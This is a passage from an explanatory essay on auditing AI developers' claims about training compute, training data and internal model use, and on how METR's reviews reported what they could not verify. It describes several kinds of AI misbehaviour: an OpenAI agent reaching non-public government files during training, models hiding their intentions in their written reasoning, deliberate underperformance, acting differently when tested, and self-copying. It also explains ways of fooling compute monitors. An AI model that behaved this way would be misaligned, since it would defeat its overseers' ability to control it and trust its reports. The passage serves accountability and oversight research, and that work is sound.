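In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) made further progress on parts of the design by building a signed log of training. Each training step adds an entry with fingerprints of the data used and of the model before and after the step. Each entry depends on the one before, so changing one breaks the chain. The system also re-runs random steps to check whether they were falsified. If it re-ran 1% of all steps, a developer that falsified 500 steps would have less than a 1% chance of escaping every check.

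This could help with the second site, because any training there that changed the model's parameters would have to appear in the log. But if the developer used the site to generate synthetic data, the log would record the data and not the compute used to generate it, and EU rules count that compute. Liu and Sharma tested their system only on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and it made the largest one take up to 19% longer to train. The fast version also relies on hidden software and on the assumption that the developer cannot forge it. *AIBoMGen* (2026), another system for signing training records, is a prototype that handles only simpler tasks on tables and images.

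Inspectors could also re-run part of the training themselves, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests. Repeating 0.1% of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1,000 of the chips in the example about three days at 40% utilisation. This is affordable, but the inspectors would need the training data and the saved versions of the model, which a developer may be reluctant to hand over. Re-running also tests only the training that the developer declared.

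Power records can cover work that the developer didn't declare, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that they can't, on their own, distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. More detailed measurements do this better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

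But the operator can sabotage the monitor by training during the initial recordings that set its alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings, the monitor missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment also used a small model on one chip. The monitor detects training but does not count operations, so an auditor would still have to estimate the total.

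Network records could help auditors verify some of what developers report about training compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The proposal covers only data centres that have the equipment and leaves aside undeclared computers elsewhere. Chips that sign measurements of their own activity would provide more direct evidence, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes them only as something manufacturers could design.

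Almost all of these methods have to be in place before training starts. An auditor who arrives afterwards has to rely on purchase records, bills and whatever logs the developer kept. For the next model, she could ask for a full list of the developer's chips and for monitoring equipment at the second site before agreeing to audit a claim about total training compute.

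## Reporting on training data

For example, a publisher might want to know whether a developer trained a model on the publisher's 5,000 novels. The developer claims that it used a stated procedure to filter the novels out of its data, and that it did not train the model on them.

The first claim describes something the developer did, so an auditor can read the filter's code, check the logs to confirm that the filter ran on the right data, and rerun it on a sample. The second claim is negative and covers everything the model ever learned from, so no sample of clean documents can prove it.

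Readers may mistake the first claim for the second, but the first is true even if the filter missed half the novels. An auditor can test how well the filter works. For example, she could hide 200 passages from the novels in a copy of the data, run the filter, and report how many it removed, say 160.

### What a clean sample rules out

Inspecting training data can reveal things that no developer would put in a description of it. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) points out that the public knows about child sexual abuse material in one widely used dataset only because outside researchers could inspect it. But a training corpus may hold 10 billion documents, and an auditor can read only a small sample of them.

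Suppose she picks n documents at random and finds no violation, meaning no document that the developer claims to have left out. If the true share of violations is p, the chance that one random document is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants the largest p that would still give her a clean sample 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

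p ≈ 3/n

Being 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n means that, if the rate were higher, a sample this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time.

If an auditor checks 10,000 documents and all are clean, the upper bound on the share that aren't clean is 0.03%, or 3 million documents in a corpus of 10 billion. To lower the bound to 1,000 documents, the auditor would have to check 30 million. At one minute each, that would take one person about 250 working years. To have a 95% chance of finding a single copied novel, the auditor would have to check 95% of the corpus.

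The bound also depends on her recognising every violation she sees. If she recognises only half, perhaps because the rest are translations, the bound doubles to 6 million.

Sampling works much better for claims about rates than for finding a particular work. A random sample of about 3,000 documents, none containing personal data, would support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 documents in the corpus contain it. To check for a particular novel, an auditor should search the whole corpus by computer, which can find a single copy if the wording is close enough. Neither method covers data that the developer didn't show the auditor.

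### Tests on the finished model

An auditor who doubts that she has seen all the training data can use membership inference to test the model for signs that it was trained on a given text. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that models can respond differently to records they trained on. For a language model, the tester usually measures how well the model predicts each word of a text. If it predicts a novel unusually well, the novel was probably in the training data.

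To judge whether a model predicts a novel unusually well, the tester needs to know how well the same model would have predicted it without training on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can find this out for a large commercial model, because it would mean training the model again without the novel. So nobody can say how often the test would accuse a developer that hadn't used the novel.

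Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing the text with others that the model can't have seen, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each version:

- Texts published after the developer stopped collecting data mention newer events, so the model may find them harder to predict for that reason alone.
- Texts from just before and just after that date are more alike, but the test then works only for texts from around that time. The developer may also have visited that particular website much earlier, or have given the wrong date.
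- An author can compare a published book with unpublished drafts, but publication changes what other people write. Imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never saw her books would still find "Harry Potter" more likely, because of all the reviews and fan pages.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how a developer could discredit an auditor in court. The membership inference tests in the study often flagged records that merely resembled the training data, and a developer could show the judge these false alarms.

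Membership inference tests are also fairly weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports results for one of the strongest, run on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

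Researchers keep proposing new tests. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses a model's attention signals, which reflect how it relates words to each other, and *G-Drift MIA* (2026) uses shifts in its internal features. Zhang and colleagues' argument applies even to more accurate future tests, because it concerns the missing comparison.

Their argument is about proving that a text was in the data, but a weak test is no better at proving a developer's claim that it wasn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test flags 30% of the novels a model trained on and 10% of those it didn't. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a novel was in the data, and the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to about 44%.

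Zhang and colleagues identify three kinds of reliable evidence that a model trained on particular text. The first is a canary, a meaningless random string that a publisher hides in its web pages. If the publisher picks the string at random from 1,000 candidates, a model that never trained on it has at most a 1% chance of ranking it among the 10 it predicts best, which would be a false alarm. The second is a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words, which testers can detect even when only 5% of the training text carries it. The third is a long passage that testers get the model to reproduce word for word.

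Heffernan reports in *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type* that researchers got one commercial chatbot to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. Heffernan writes for a company that sells private AI systems, so the study itself would be a better source.

All three methods can show that a text was in the training data, but not that it was absent. A model may have trained on a novel without being able to recite it, and a developer that strips hidden text from web pages would remove the canary but keep the article. Even if a model can recite a book, that doesn't show whether the developer bought it or took it from a pirate site.

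### Proofs of training data

A developer could prove to an auditor what data it trained a model on. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed that the developer give the auditor the data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. The auditor then checks whether training on this data produced the model.

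First, the auditor checks the order of the data. A formula turns the whole dataset into a random-looking number, which sets the order of the documents and the model's starting parameters. Changing a single character in the data gives a completely different order. This makes it very hard for a developer to later invent a cleaner dataset that would have produced the same model.

Next, the auditor uses the fact that a model predicts documents best soon after training on them. If the developer trained on a batch just before saving a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict the batch better than earlier ones did. Checking 1% of the documents this way adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. If a segment of the training run looks suspicious, the auditor repeats it and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint.

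Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a model with 124 million parameters. The memory test consistently detected when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to use in a segment. But it could not detect extra data, because the auditor can't test documents she doesn't know about. Retraining revealed extra data if she picked the right segment.

The method is better at confirming that a developer used the data it reported than at confirming that it used nothing else. The smallest addition in the experiments was 5% of one of 18 segments, or about 0.3% of the run. The publisher's 5,000 novels might come to 650 million tokens, less than 0.01% of a training set of 10 trillion. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until training is under way.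 The developer must also hand over some of its most sensitive material.

The signed training log that Liu and Sharma built in 2026 records each step as it happens, so the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct the run from checkpoints. But the auditor could still miss small additions to the training data. If the novels filled 40 training steps and the developer falsified the entries for those steps, an auditor who reran a random 1% of all steps would miss all 40 about two-thirds of the time.

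### Deleted, licensed and generated data

Sampling and searching both require documents that the auditor can read. If the developer has deleted some of them, she can look for download lists, invoices or digital fingerprints of the files. A fingerprint can confirm that the data included an exact copy of a known file, but it won't match a copy that differs by even one character. She should also find out when the developer deleted the documents and under what policy. The timing matters because deleting documents after training doesn't remove their influence on the model.

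The contract for licensed data may forbid the developer from showing the data to anyone. The auditor can ask the supplier to grant access or to confirm directly what it delivered. The supplier's confirmation would be evidence from outside the developer, but it would cover only that supplier's data.

Data generated by other models makes the claim ambiguous. If one model trained on the novels and a second model trained on stories the first one wrote, the publisher might think the second model also trained on the novels, while the developer would probably disagree. They should settle the definition before the audit starts. If another company owns the first model, the auditor may have no way to find out what that model was trained on.

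### The EU's public summary

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain. The table compares some of these requirements with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026):

| Kind of data | What the template asks for | OpenAI's answer |
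|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type | Common Crawl (an archive of web pages), with no version |
| Websites the developer crawled | The top 10% of domain names, by amount of content | Categories such as "legal and government resources", with no names |
| Licensed data | Whether there are licences, and for what type of content | "Other", covering text, images, video and audio |
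| Other private datasets | Names, but only if already public | A general description |
| Generated data | The models that produced it | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and unnamed internal and third-party models |

OpenAI is not unusual in this. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled. It also explained that each version of Common Crawl contains different pages, so nobody can look up what a developer might have used without knowing the version. The average transparency grade the lab gave was a C. In January, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) had found only five summaries to assess, and none from the six large developers it checked first.

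These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, and a good grade doesn't mean readers learn much about the data. Bria AI got an A for usefulness, although its model used only licensed data and the template requires very little information about licensed data.

Even a perfect summary wouldn't help the publisher much. The novels could be in Common Crawl, on a website outside the top 10%, or in a private dataset that the developer doesn't have to name. The European Commission doesn't require a list of works, and its AI Office won't check whether a developer used specific works. A similar California law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works either, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

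The summary is more useful to an auditor with access to the company. She can list every source in the training records and check that the summary covers each one. She can also confirm that the size bands are right, though the top band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

Some answers are too vague even for that. OpenAI wrote that it had collected "some data" by 6 August 2026, which would be true even if it had collected one page by then and the rest afterwards. It also answered "no" to using interactions with the model and "yes" to using those with its other products, including ChatGPT. Both answers could be right if "the model" means only Astra, which hadn't been released, but an auditor would have to ask OpenAI whether it does.

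### A report on the novels

The auditor can give an ordinary opinion on the developer's claim about its filter, because she can examine the procedure from start to finish. She can also give one on a claim about a rate, as long as she states the sample size and the bound. If the publisher only wants to know whether certain passages are in the data, agreed-upon procedures would work well, since the publisher can supply the novels and choose the search.

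For the negative claim, the parties should agree from the start on two separate conclusions, like those of the nuclear inspectors, one about the data that the developer declared and one about everything else. The auditor might write:

> We searched all 10 billion documents the developer declared and still holds, and found no passage of 50 words or more from the publisher's 5,000 novels. We also checked 10,000 of these documents, chosen at random, for paraphrases and translations of the novels. We found none, but this result is consistent with up to about 3 million documents in the data containing them. We do not express an opinion on whether the developer trained the model on the novels in any other way. In March 2026 it deleted a dataset it had used early in training, under a policy it adopted two years before it hired us. The surviving records show the size of this dataset but not its contents.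 The developer also used text generated by another company's model, and that company declined to tell us what it had trained its model on.

The developer may object to the figure of 3 million, given that the auditor found nothing. But without that figure, many readers would assume that 10,000 clean documents had settled the question. The developer might also offer a signed statement that the deleted dataset contained no novels. The auditor could mention this statement but not treat it as a substitute for the data. If the model recited a whole chapter of a novel during her tests, she would have evidence against the claim and would have to report that it was false.

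## Reporting on the internal use of AI models

Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that outsiders rarely get to examine a model during such a period. Staff may also use versions without the usual safety filters, and internal models often have access to the company's code and training systems.

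Suppose an insurer wants to know how a developer used its unreleased models from July to September. The developer claims that only approved staff used the models, that all use went through a gateway that records and monitors every session, and that no session broke the company's rules. A session is one task for a model, which could be a single question or a day's work by an AI agent.

### What the auditor has to establish

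The auditor needs to answer five questions, and the usual evidence for each could be incomplete:

| Question | Main evidence | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which models did the company use? | Its inventory of models | A version that one team made and never listed |
| Who used them? | Access logs | The people behind a shared account |
| What could the models do? | Permission settings | Permissions that someone widened for a week and then restored |
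| What safeguards applied? | Monitoring records | Sessions that didn't go through the gateway |
| Over what period? | Dated logs for all three months | Logs that the company has already deleted |

The parties also have to agree on what counts as internal use. Delaney and colleagues include unreleased models, and public models that staff use with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines internal use by the task, and includes any model used for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data. If staff generate training data with an ordinary public model, that use counts only under the second definition.

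A developer could also call some of its use "research". According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), current rules do not clearly separate exempt research from regulated deployment, so a system that a company relies on every day might go unregulated. The auditor can avoid this problem by listing the activities that her report covers, including training and testing.

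### What the rules ask developers to disclose

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this provision to growing concern about AI systems that evade the controls on them. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law doesn't define.

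California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to a California Assembly analysis, one of the changes to the bill removed such assessments from the public disclosure requirements. The bill requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new model, but it defines "deploy" as making the model available to third parties, so a model used only by staff does not require a report.

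New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording. In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice must tell the AI Office how they have used a model and how they expect to use it, including to build or evaluate other models. Delaney and colleagues say it is less clear whether the EU's AI Act itself covers internal use.

An auditor can easily confirm that a developer sent its summary on time. But Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal use a developer should disclose, so the rules give the auditor few criteria for judging whether the summary is complete.

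The two proposals could fill part of this gap. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Delaney and colleagues ask how many people have each kind of access, whether models can widen their own permissions, and what share of known bad behaviour the monitoring catches. They also want companies to explain any omission, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate choice from an oversight.

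Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments were active at once and how long each had been running, but treated these questions as lower priority. That choice may be reasonable for a public disclosure, but an auditor needs both answers to test whether the inventory is complete.

### Testing the records for gaps

To find out what a list leaves out, an auditor has to start from something other than the list. If an accountant picks ten televisions from a shop's stock list and finds them all on the shelves, she knows those ten exist. To learn whether the list is complete, she has to pick items from the shelves and look for them on the list.

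An auditor can check the log of internal use against the hours the developer's chips spent running models. Suppose the chips spent 10 million hours running models from July to September, and the 30 million sessions in the gateway's log account for 9.3 million of them. The other 700,000 hours could have gone to harmless experiments or to use that bypassed the gateway. If they went to sessions like the recorded ones, the log is missing about 2.3 million sessions. The auditor can ask which teams used the chips and whether any record of their work survives. Like compute accounting for a training run, this comparison covers only the chips she knows about.

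*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests other tests that would help. An auditor can compare the digital fingerprint of the model in use with that of the model the company tested for safety. She can also search the history of code and settings for undocumented changes, which might reveal that someone widened permissions for a week.

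Gomez and colleagues also give a hypothetical audit finding in which a company deleted important data under its normal retention policy before anyone investigated an incident. An auditor covering a three-month period should therefore ask the company to suspend deletion before the period starts.

Interviews can reveal things that nobody recorded, such as a shortcut that engineers use when the gateway is slow. But each engineer knows mainly about her own team, so the auditor needs to speak to people across the company, preferably without their managers present.

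An auditor who works on site can find out whether safeguards function as the documents claim. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that suffered a large data breach in 2017. It had incident-handling policies and a risk register, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. However, an auditor on site can't observe what staff did before the auditor arrived.

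### An honest statement can be wrong

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because regulators could later hold them to what they wrote. But a company can also be wrong about its own models without meaning to mislead.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics during a training exercise. Officials don't believe it accessed any personal medical information. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the Australian government says OpenAI learned of this in August and notified the authorities on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to 19 June and reports that OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review.

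Suppose an auditor had asked OpenAI on 31 July to sign a statement that it knew of no unauthorised access by its models to Australian government systems. On this timeline, managers could have signed honestly, but a reader would probably have concluded, wrongly, that there had been none.

The retrospective review found the access about eight weeks after it happened, so some evidence must have survived. An auditor who searched the same records in July might have found the access sooner. If the only evidence had been in logs that the company deleted after 30 days, it would have been gone by late July, and the August review would have found nothing. The auditor should therefore ask the company what it knows, what it searched before signing, and when it searched.

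The definition of internal use also matters, because the incident happened during training and a claim that covered only "deployed" models might have left it out.

SB 53 would not have revealed the incident sooner. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, so even if the Medicare incident had met the law's narrow definition, the 15 days would have started only in August. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption is fair to a developer that made an honest mistake, but it means readers can't treat the threat of a penalty as evidence that a statement is true.

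Safeguards can also weaken unintentionally. Some monitoring systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If a developer trains a model on whether that reasoning looks acceptable, the model may learn to hide its intentions. Delaney and colleagues report at least two incidents in which Anthropic did this by accident, affecting Mythos Preview and two other models. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the mistake had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. An auditor who checked only that the monitoring was switched on would have missed the problem.

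### What a clean sample of sessions rules out

The auditor can also check a random sample of the recorded sessions for violations of the company's rules. Nobody can read a million sessions, so she will probably use an AI monitor. Because the monitor will miss some violations, she then has to adjust the 3/n bound used earlier for training documents, where n is now the number of sessions she checks.

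If the true share of sessions with a violation is p, and the monitor detects a share d of violations, the chance that it flags a random session is d × p. Putting this in place of p in the earlier formula gives:

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

Suppose the monitor checks 1 million sessions, detects 60% of violations, and flags nothing. The auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/(0.6 × 1,000,000), or 5 per million. Across all 30 million sessions, there could be up to about 150 violations, compared with 90 if the monitor detected every violation.

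The monitor's detection rate is an estimate. If the auditor planted 100 violations and the monitor caught 60, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, because 100 tests is a small sample. If the monitor also caught 90 real violations, a 60% rate would imply 150 in total, but at 50% there could be 180. The auditor should probably report the more cautious figure of 180.

The planted violations may also be easier to spot than real ones. If the monitor catches only 20% of real violations, there could be 450 of them. Delaney and colleagues recommend testing monitors against models that developers have deliberately trained to misbehave. This is more realistic than planting obvious violations, but a model trained to sabotage code in one way may not resemble a model that sabotages it in another.

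Checking every session would help a lot. If the monitor ran on all 30 million and there were four violations, the chance that it would miss all four would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. So if it flagged nothing, the auditor could be 95% confident that there were at most three. But this assumes that misses are independent. If the monitor can't recognise one type of violation at all, it could miss thousands of them.

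In practice, the monitor would also flag sessions with no violation, and someone would have to review them. If it wrongly flagged 1 session in 1,000, a sample of 1 million would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If tired reviewers then dismissed one in ten of the real violations it flagged, the overall detection rate would fall from 60% to 54%.

How much these figures matter depends on the kind of violation. An insurer may not care about 150 sessions in which staff used a model to plan a holiday. But a single session in which a model copied itself outside the company could be material, and a sample of this size can't rule that out. The calculations also exclude any sessions that the gateway didn't record.

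### How quickly a conclusion ages

An accurate conclusion about July to September is still true in October, but the insurer wants to know about the months ahead and will be tempted to assume that little has changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. At that rate, a company could release three more models before its next annual audit. Gomez and colleagues also describe rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, but these would only partly solve the problem. If a review had started on 24 February, when an early version of Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic, it would have finished on the day the model was announced at the earliest.

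The auditor should at least state the period in the conclusion, so that anyone who quotes the conclusion also quotes the period. She can also set conditions under which the report expires. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings should lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. For internal use, the conditions might include a more capable model, wider permissions, or a change to the monitoring.

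The developer will usually be the one who has to notice when an expiry condition is met. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports triggered by significant changes rely on developers to monitor themselves. They propose a new report after each significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Delaney and colleagues also recommend quarterly reports, because many small changes can add up to a large one. They would give developers 14 days to update a report if a change undermines the case that internal use is safe. An auditor can likewise combine expiry conditions with a fixed date, so her report lapses even if the developer tells her nothing.

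Gomez and colleagues expect the results of model tests to go out of date fastest, findings about logging and access more slowly, and findings about who makes decisions slowest. An auditor could therefore review the board's role once a year and the monitoring every quarter.

She could also monitor some things continuously, for instance by receiving an automatic alert whenever a new model starts running or someone edits the gateway's settings. She could then respond to changes sooner. But continuous auditing is expensive to set up, and an alert system that relies on the gateway's records won't detect anything missing from them.

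Even a conclusion about the past may need correcting. If an auditor had reported on 31 July that she knew of no unauthorised access in June, OpenAI's review would have contradicted her report within two weeks. The contract should therefore require the developer to tell the auditor about violations it discovers later, and allow her to amend or withdraw her report.

### A report on three months of internal use

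A single opinion on all the developer's claims would probably be a disclaimer, because 7% of the chip-hours are unexplained. A limited-assurance conclusion could hide the fact that the monitor misses 40% of violations. As with training data, two separate conclusions fit better, here on recorded and unrecorded use. The auditor might write:

> In our opinion, from 1 July to 30 September 2026, the developer's gateway monitored its recorded sessions in the way the developer describes. We checked a random sample of 1 million of these 30 million sessions and found no violations of the company's rules. Our monitor caught 60 of the 100 violations we planted, so this result is consistent with up to about 180 violations across all 30 million sessions, or more if real ones are harder to detect. We do not express an opinion on whether staff used any model outside the gateway. The recorded sessions account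 for 93% of the time that the developer's chips spent running models. Managers told us that the rest went on short experiments, but the company had deleted the logs for that time after 14 days, under a policy it adopted in 2024. This report expires on 31 December 2026, or earlier if the developer starts using a more capable model, widens its models' permissions or changes its monitoring. The developer has agreed to tell us of any such change within three days, and we will publish a notice.

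Some details belong in a confidential annex. Delaney and colleagues recommend one for information about defences against malicious employees, who could use a description of the monitoring to avoid it. They also warn that misbehaving AI systems might read what a company publishes. The auditor could give the insurer the list of planted violations privately and publish only how many the monitor caught.

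The insurer could make its cover conditional on the developer keeping the logs of short experiments for a year. The auditor could then account for the missing 7% in the next report, unless the developer had used the chips for something it did not want to record.

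## What AI evaluators have written when they could not verify something

Evaluators of AI companies have to tell readers what they could not check, though they don't issue the accountants' four opinions. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, 19 of which METR carried out in partnership with AI companies. Since August 2025, METR and other evaluators have tried several ways of describing what they could not check.

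A report may leave out evidence because the evaluator couldn't get it, or because the evaluator saw it and agreed not to publish it. Only the first is a scope limitation. Accountants don't publish their working papers either, so redacting a report doesn't in itself weaken its conclusion. But readers then depend on the evaluator to tell them whether the redacted material matters.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

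METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automating AI research or from a model copying itself and running out of control. METR could test the model and use AI to review the model's reasoning. But test results can mislead for reasons only the developer knows, such as training that hid one of the model's abilities.

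METR therefore asked OpenAI to respond to an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions the evaluation depended on. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

Readers could not see everything behind that confidence because some material was redacted. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong: some details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. A list like this helps readers understand what kind of material is missing, but more of them would have seen it in the report itself.

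The result most resembles an unmodified opinion that relies partly on written representations. METR used the answers mainly to support its own tests, but if it had no other way to test an assumption, it had only OpenAI's answer to rely on.

METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and said that many of its checks relied on specific assurances from OpenAI. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

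### Testing Anthropic's answers

In October 2025, METR published a checklist in full for the first time in these cases, along with an account of how it had tested the answers. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces ten assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm, but not Anthropic's answers. They included:

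- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability.
- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training, although Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- The model's written reasoning did not appear misleadingly honest or harmless for any reason that Anthropic knew of.
- Anthropic had shared everything else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the most the model could do.

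The checklist's final item is about completeness, like the statement that accountants ask managers to sign. METR asked Anthropic to let the company's employees read the answers, since someone who knew that an answer was wrong might then object. METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, but interviewed only one before publication. That employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the checklist.

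One interview is weak evidence. Suppose an answer was false, and one in four of the employees METR could interview knew this and would say so. A single interview would then have a 25% chance of exposing the false answer, while eight would have about a 90% chance. But METR told readers how many people it had spoken to, so they can discount the result accordingly.

METR learned more by asking follow-up questions. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but the review would have relied on a mistake if METR had accepted that answer.

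METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute (the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown between models. Anthropic had redacted these estimates from its public report. METR considered them, together with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, the only redactions material to its assessment. METR says in the main text that it saw the estimates and agreed with redacting them, but it doesn't say until the appendix that it couldn't verify them. That statement should have been beside the conclusion it affected, because readers could easily assume that METR had checked the figures it saw.

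METR assessed the redactions on four points:

1. How much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
2. Whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons
3. Whether the redactions balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's
4. Whether they were material to any disagreement between METR and Anthropic

The evaluator found Anthropic's redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Without that confirmation, readers would have had to wonder whether Anthropic had also removed text from paragraphs that looked complete.

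### Separate ratings with an overall conclusion

METR also reviewed 16 of Anthropic's claims. For each one, it separately rated the reasoning and the information provided as sufficient, as having a significant but non-critical problem, or as having a problem critical enough to change METR's view of the conclusion. It found no critical problems, and it agreed with 14 of the claims and mostly agreed with the other two.

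METR's review combines separate verdicts with an overall opinion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. METR also explains how each problem affects that conclusion, which avoids one danger of separate verdicts. For example, it objected that Opus 4 might learn to hide bad intentions without putting them in writing. METR said this slightly reduced its confidence, but thought the possibility unlikely given the model's limited abilities.

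Among standard audit opinions, METR's conclusion is closest to an unmodified one. An accountant who couldn't verify a material estimate might have had to qualify her opinion, but METR had other evidence about the model's abilities, including its own earlier tests.

An earlier version of the published review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems before publication. The fixes help anyone relying on the company's final report, but readers learn less about how carefully it wrote the first draft.

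### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

In its next two reviews of Anthropic, METR published separate reviews of Anthropic's original report and a corrected draft, and recommended that people read the review of the original. This gives readers a record of what Anthropic wrote before anyone outside the company objected.

In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. Its main doubt was whether Anthropic's alignment tests would have caught everything, because the model might have behaved differently when it recognised a test. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

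That admission shows that part of the confidence came from events after the release, so the review could not have supported a decision to release the model as strongly. The conclusion resembles an unmodified opinion with reservations about the reasoning. It wasn't formally qualified, because METR agreed with the whole claim.

In May, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk that a model could automate research and development in any field. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but did not think Anthropic's evidence adequately supported this conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

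METR confirmed that the risk is very low but rejected the claim that the developer's report shows this. In accounting terms, it gave an unmodified opinion on the first claim and an adverse opinion on the second. A developer would prefer to quote the first opinion, but an insurer deciding whether to trust the developer's next report should care more about the second, because there won't be months of public use to rely on.

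METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Even one missing answer can matter in a small survey, and an auditor should look for this mistake wherever a company reports that it found no problems.

### The redaction statement

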